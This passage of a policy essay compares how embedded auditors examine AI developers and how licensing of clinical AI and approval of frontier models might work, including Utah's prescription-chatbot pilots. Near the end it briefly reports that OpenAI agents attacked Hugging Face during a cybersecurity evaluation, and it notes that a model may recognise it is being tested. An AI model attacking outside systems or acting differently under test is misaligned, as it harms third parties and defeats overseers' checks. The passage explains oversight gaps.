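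| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Possible redactions | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
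| What the auditor may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which statements OpenAI would not confirm | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-like".

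OpenAI's four assessors differ mainly in how freely they can talk to its staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out that only two of them seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, its team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule might well deter employees from reporting problems. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if it has a formal statement from OpenAI or evidence of its own. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

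OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the assessor finds that OpenAI released a model too early, a delay mainly helps OpenAI.

### What METR found

METR was already working at Anthropic before the October announcement. From August to late October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3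 times.

METR's audit gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had left out. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report made this claim less confidently. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed a lower figure, such as 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

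Outsiders have to take much of an independent audit on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and list what was missing, so readers know roughly how much evidence was removed but cannot check the reasoning that depends on it.

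METR's rights vary by agreement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of the companies could block the final report, but any of them could have dropped out without METR announcing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on good relations with these companies. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

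Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Money is less of a problem, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models.

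Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR can embarrass the company, which is probably why the right to publish matters more than the number of desks. A regulator that relied on METR's reports could delay a release, but it would need to see the redacted evidence.

### Proposals for auditing bodies

Some of these arrangements will soon be compulsory. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires independent compliance audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting in 2028. The developers must commission the audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), so they will hire the auditors themselves, as employers do in New York. If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan could pass easily.

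AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, endorsed the Illinois bill. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. AVERI has also tried a method with Google that hides the evaluator's test prompts from the company. A certifier could use it to keep examination questions secret for longer.

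Another proposal is for governments to license private regulators and leave the checking to them. In the version Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government decides what outcomes it wants, and several licensed regulators compete to find good ways of achieving them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. The American nonprofit Fathom promotes a version called independent verification organisations. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill along these lines, would have let the state's attorney general approve such bodies. As first written, it would also have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified their system.

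Supporters point out that private verifiers can pay for scarce experts and update their tests faster than a legislature can. The legal defence also gives companies a reason to volunteer. But it gives them more reason to prefer a lenient verifier too, because a certificate would protect the company in court as well as impress customers, and an injured patient would have to overcome it. The state could withdraw a bad verifier's approval, but only if somebody noticed, and New York's department found one problem where the comptroller found 17. Random assignment and repeated checks, as in Gujarat, would help. However, the 2023 proposal relies on competition to improve the verifiers, and random assignment would remove much of that competition.

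### When the tests themselves are weak

An auditor can check that a company reported all its results, drew its sample fairly and tested the version it sells, but repeating a poor test won't make it informative.

METR encountered this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model did so well on most of the existing tests that they could no longer settle the question. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had agreed and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of the staff might have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The respondents could also all have been wrong about the model. METR (2026) found that the original report did not adequately support its conclusion,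 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review was a useful correction, but it did not provide a test that could settle whether the model could replace these researchers.

METR's measurements have similar difficulties. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its choices about what to detect in the model's runs and how to treat it, so another competent auditor might have published a quite different number. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that access matters less without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

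Auditors also have few ways to catch deliberate deception. METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on internal documents, written answers and interviews. It had to assume many of the answers were given in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. TÜV Rheinland also assumed good faith on the part of PIP.

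An honest company and a careful auditor could agree on the wrong number of harmful renewals by the prescription system. Suppose both use the same guide to decide which renewals were harmful, and both find five in September. Both would miss the lithium patients who were poisoned after buying ibuprofen without a prescription, because the system did not collect that information and so it is not in the records. To find those patients, the auditor would have to compare the renewals with hospital admissions for lithium poisoning, which the company could have done itself.

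## Licensing schemes proposed and tried

An auditor who traced the poisoning of lithium patients to the prescription system could publish her findings but could not stop clinics from using it. A licensing authority could stop them, and several groups of American researchers have proposed one for clinical AI. Utah has already suspended some of its rules for a few companies. The federal government has also begun to intervene in the release of the most capable general-purpose models.

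### Treating clinical AI as a practitioner

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying spots on a lung scan. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that device rules suit generative models badly, because one model can interpret a blood test, suggest an antibiotic dose and answer a patient's questions. They would license these models much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorse this approach and want AI to pass the examination that doctors take. They think licensing matters most for systems that plan and act without supervision.

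| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Separate tests for each skill the system will use | The doctors' licensing examination and any relevant specialty examination, at or above the human median |
| Supervised entry | A pilot in a nationally accredited centre | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Scope of practice | Approved functions, patients and degree of independence, which each hospital can narrow | Approved tasks in one setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing alone |
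| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus data on performance in use | Every one or two years, with monitoring in between |
| Discipline | A board can order a patch, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence | A federal office certifies the system, and states handle enforcement |
| Liability | The clinician and hospital for restricted or higher-risk work, the developer as independence grows | The organisation that uses the system carries "real responsibility" |

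Bakul Patel, a Google executive who used to lead the FDA's digital health work, and David Blumenthal of Harvard make a similar proposal. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that they would have clinical AI take certification examinations, work under expert clinicians and requalify over time. The FDA or a new public-private board could certify and decertify systems. Patel and Blumenthal call this an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme. If no law forbade uncertified tools, a company that lost its certificate could keep selling to clinics willing to use its tool.

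Supervised entry would give a regulator the most useful evidence, because it shows how the system works with real patients and staff. Supervisors' opinions may be less informative than they seem, though. Among newly trained hospital doctors, supervisors' ratings had no detectable relation to patient deaths, so an AI "residency" should record patient outcomes as well as supervisors' opinions.

Discipline also works differently for software. A doctor keeps most of her old skills when a board sends her for retraining, but a patched model is a new version, so the board would need to repeat at least some of the original tests before lifting a suspension.

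The liability rules could put pressure on the wrong person. Chevon Rariy, a doctor who advises the FDA on digital health, told Craven that clinicians are already burnt out and cannot realistically audit every output of an AI system. Making a supervising doctor liable for errors she has no time to find gives her a reason to refuse the job without making her better at it. Developer liability makes more sense when the fault is in the model, and Bressman and colleagues would shift liability toward the developer as supervision decreases.

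Both proposals leave some of the checking to hospitals. Bergman told Penn LDI that hospitals should test a system on their own patients, and cited the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning. This tool, built into widely used medical-record software, predicts which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis at their hospital and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. The developer had reported much better results.

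Small clinics could not run a study like that, which is one argument for a national body. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Its certificates would bind the states. The fees are less of a worry than in private auditing, because developers could not switch to a more lenient office. Bressman and colleagues would have the FDA assess systems before release, state medical boards handle discipline, and a federal body keep their standards consistent.

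### A model bill for the states

Congress has not created such a body, and some campaigners would rather leave the job to the states. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislators to adapt and introduce. The institute is a think tank founded by technology investor Joe Lonsdale.

The bill would license the company that runs a clinical AI service. A new company would normally spend two years in a regulatory sandbox, a trial period in which the state could limit its patients, places and tasks or require doctors to review its decisions. It could then get a full licence if its performance met human benchmarks, which the bill bases on a "reasonably prudent" clinician in the same specialty. Courts use similar phrases for the minimum care a patient can demand, so a doctor who is well below average may still meet the standard.

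Cicero argues that patients will use AI for medical advice whatever legislators do, and that long waits for doctors already harm people. The argument has some merit, because in the Chilean study described earlier, having fewer doctors raised hospital deaths. Refusing a reasonably good system can therefore harm patients too.

But the bill puts much of the burden of proof on the regulator. It presumes that AI services are allowed unless the state identifies a specific risk and supports it with data. If the state misses its deadline for a decision, usually 90 days after the application is complete, the company can swear that it meets the minimum requirements and receive a provisional licence for up to another 90 days. At 50,000 renewals a month, the prescription system could handle 150,000 under a 90-day provisional licence.

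New restrictions would be hard to adopt. Any general rule that materially narrowed what these services may do would need written evidence of a safety risk and a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a nine-member advisory board. Four members would be clinicians, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as health technology, ethics or administration. The four experts could therefore block a restriction that all the clinicians and the public member wanted.

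Some limits in the sandbox would also have large exceptions. A company could treat patients outside its permitted area or above its patient limit if they consented, had a doctor's referral or attestation, and met one of several conditions, such as having several chronic illnesses or living somewhere short of doctors. Patients with several chronic illnesses often take many medicines, so they are among those with whom a cautious regulator would most want to start small.

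Unlike the academic proposals, the bill requires a form of replicability. Companies would have to keep every version of their model's parameters, logic and prompts for two years, so that an inspector could "replay" a decision. However, the rule exempts components that the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. An inspector investigating a lithium renewal could therefore recover the exact prompt but be unable to replay the decision because the supplier had since retired the model.

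The bill requires malpractice insurance that accounts for the number of patients, and gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. Those are ordinary limits for a single American doctor. If one flaw injured 100 patients, $3 million would come to $30,000 each. The bill would also cap pain-and-suffering damages for companies in the sandbox that substantially complied with the law, except in cases such as gross negligence.

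Under the bill, the state's licensing director could suspend or revoke a company's licence, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill gives the director exclusive authority over these companies and forbids other licensing boards, including the medical board, to restrict their services.

ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* has almost the same text. ALEC, an association of conservative state legislators and businesses, posts drafts that its members submit. A draft becomes official ALEC policy only after a task force debates it and the legislators on ALEC's board approve it. Because their texts are so similar, the two bills are not evidence that two groups reached the same view separately.

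### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah began its first pilot in January 2026 without creating a new kind of licence. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months and lets Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot. The agreement disclaims any endorsement of the technology, but its legal effect is much like that of a licence, because it permits something that state law would otherwise reserve for licensed professionals.

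The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. The chatbot may renew prescriptions for specified chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

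A pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has collected but does not normally contain blood test results. A system that relied on it would have to use the patient's memory to check the six-month lithium rule. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether access to patients' existing health records should be a condition of the pilot. It compared the chatbot's information with what doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison for an ordinary renewal, but a doctor who renewed lithium without seeing the blood test would also be making a mistake.

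*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah had four pilots by October, run by Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI. Nolla's goes further than Doctronic's because the system decides on a new treatment. A patient scans her face with an app that costs $4.99 a month and answers questions about her medical history. The system scores the severity of her acne and chooses from eight approved topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The pilot lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate acne.

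| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | A doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | A doctor reviews the first 100 prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy |
| Second phase | A doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards | A doctor reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, once a week |
| Third phase | Doctors check a random sample | A doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

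Even if doctors found no harmful prescription among Nolla's first 500, the true rate could still be as high as one in 167, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for skin creams, but 500 cases would be far too few for lithium. Nolla's chief executive said that the creams' side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. A more serious danger is that the system mistakes another skin disease for acne and the patient treats the wrong condition for months.

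### What the Utah data can show

The best-known figure for Doctronic is the company's claim that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, which Deseret News (2026) reported when the pilot began. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), by Doctronic's researchers, had reported that treatment plans matched in 99.2% of 500 online urgent-care visits and the leading diagnosis in 81%. These patients had new complaints, so the study is only indirect evidence about renewing long-term medicines.

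Utah requires better data from the pilot itself. Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns that a renewal caused. In April the state invited its medical board to review the results as they became available.

High agreement can hide a serious weakness when most requests are safe. Suppose doctors would refuse 20 of 1,000 requests, and the system refuses only ten of those and approves everything else. It agrees with the doctors 99% of the time. They confirm 99% of its approvals and all of its refusals, so both rates that Utah asks for are high, even though the system approved half of the requests it should have refused. The state could detect this from the request counts used to calculate the rates, if doctors had reviewed every request.

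Agreement may also be too high because the reviewing doctor sees the system's recommendation first. A doctor with a long queue may approve a renewal that she would have questioned if she had decided on her own. Utah could measure this effect by hiding the recommendation for a random sample of requests and comparing the results.

Utah is observing the chatbot in use, without a comparison group in the review phases. The state can estimate how often the chatbot and the doctors disagree, and it could estimate how often renewals harm patients if someone followed up with them. But it would need a comparison group to conclude that the chatbot is safer than ordinary renewals, leaves fewer patients without medicine, or saves doctors time. People who choose to renew online may be younger and healthier than those who go to a clinic, so they might have fewer problems whoever handled their requests.

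Utah could create a fair comparison by randomly assigning some patients to get access to the chatbot at once and others six months later. If 12 in 10,000 patients went to hospital because of their medicines after ordinary renewals and 8 in 10,000 did after chatbot renewals, each group would need about 98,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of missed doses could be much smaller, because missed doses are far more common.

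### The medical boards object

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April 2026 asking for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. They wrote that a clinician needs to reassess the patient at every refill, adjusting doses and checking for side effects and new interactions. They warned that patients who keep refilling without this could stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that they had heard about the agreement only after the system was in use.

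The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor was checking every renewal, and several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The department also reminded the board that its role was advisory. Either the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or Doctronic can cancel the pilot at any time, for any reason.

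The department's answer was reasonable for the first phase, but the board is mainly worried about what happens after it. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. ABC News reported that the five AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors. They might judge the software well and still miss the kind of clinical danger that worries the board, such as a drug becoming unsafe as a patient's kidneys decline.

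Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, supports licensing AI but not Utah's approach. He compares the state's pilot to American medicine before there were common standards for training. In his view, companies are choosing their own benchmarks, persuading a regulator to accept them, and promising to study performance later. He also thinks Doctronic's system counts as a medical device under FDA guidance, while Utah and Doctronic consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests to Bressman that the present law is at best unclear.

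Other medical organisations want a human to remain responsible. The American Medical Association says AI cannot be licensed as a physician, in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has urged medical boards to be more vigilant about AI in clinical decisions.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) emphasised human accountability in its 2024 policy on AI. In May 2026 it set up a group to write recommendations or model guidelines, especially for AI that works with little or no supervision by doctors (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The recommendations followed in December and call for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). The recommendations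 will bind companies only where states adopt them.

Doctors have a financial interest in being the only people who can prescribe, and Cicero's bill treats that as a reason to keep medical boards away from AI. It would be better to let a board require a pause if it can show what harm it expects and what evidence would settle the matter. Utah may be moving partly in this direction. Slides from the State of Utah describe a work group that would review evidence about proposed AI systems and advise the medical board. They also list problems the group would face, including the lack of a standard way to report near misses.

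### Approving frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models are often called frontier models. A regulator deciding whether to approve one is less concerned with how often it makes mistakes than with whether it could do something very dangerous, such as help attack a power grid.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's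 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result is a licensing system in practice.

That description fits the test of legal effect. A company can decline to join a voluntary scheme, but after June it could not be confident that the government would leave its model on the market. Yet companies lack much of what an ordinary licence gives its holder. A doctor knows the requirements before she applies and can defend herself at a hearing before she loses her licence. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether its tests are good. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help people use it, but the government could publish its criteria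 without the results.

Withdrawing a frontier model also affects everyone who builds on it. If the prescription system had depended on one of Anthropic's two models, clinics would have needed another way to handle renewals for 19 days.

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If testers get a model to break into a secure computer, they have shown that it can. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have used the wrong prompts, or the model may have recognised the test. Thirty days is a short time to work out which. Passing would also be weak evidence that a model is safe to use in medicine. A model that poses no threat to national security could still renew a lithium prescription for someone with failing kidneys. Bergman told Penn LDI that the order sets up reviews of models, whereas the risk to patients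 depends on how a clinic deploys them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
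- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary licence, because the company would have to wait for permission. A regulator that only has the power to block must notice the danger and act in time. Waiting also has disadvantages, particularly if the new model is safer than the one it replaces or fixes a security flaw.

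Approval before release also comes too late for harm a model does while it is still inside the company. According to METR's investigation in August 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule about releases would not by itself have stopped them. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the attack earlier. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, so companies could not choose them as they choose today's embedded evaluators. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

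### What each scheme asks for

| Scheme | Test results | Explanation or replicability | Who is accountable | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Skill tests, supervised pilot, yearly retests | Neither is a listed condition | Clinician, hospital or developer, depending on independence | A licensing board; a hospital can switch the system off locally |
| Patel and Blumenthal | Examinations, supervised use, recertification | Neither is a listed condition | Still to be settled | Possibly the FDA or a national board |
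| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Examinations, supervised cases, monitoring | Neither is a listed condition | Largely the organisation using the system | Federal certifier, with states enforcing |
| Cicero and ALEC bills | Human benchmarks, annual reports | Replay of stored versions, except for outside models | The licensed company, with some damages capped | The state's licensing director |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Agreement with doctors, complaints, known harms | Neither is a listed condition | The company, and patients can still sue | The state's AI policy office |
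| June 2026 federal framework | Government access before release | Criteria not public | The developer | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Three bills in Congress | Government evaluations | Neither is a main provision | The developer; the SAFE AI Act adds liability to third parties | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

All these schemes rely mainly on test results and on someone to hold responsible. The power to withdraw permission protects patients only if whoever holds it learns of any harm. Doctronic may never hear of an injury that a hospital treats, so Utah could ask hospitals to report such cases directly to the state.
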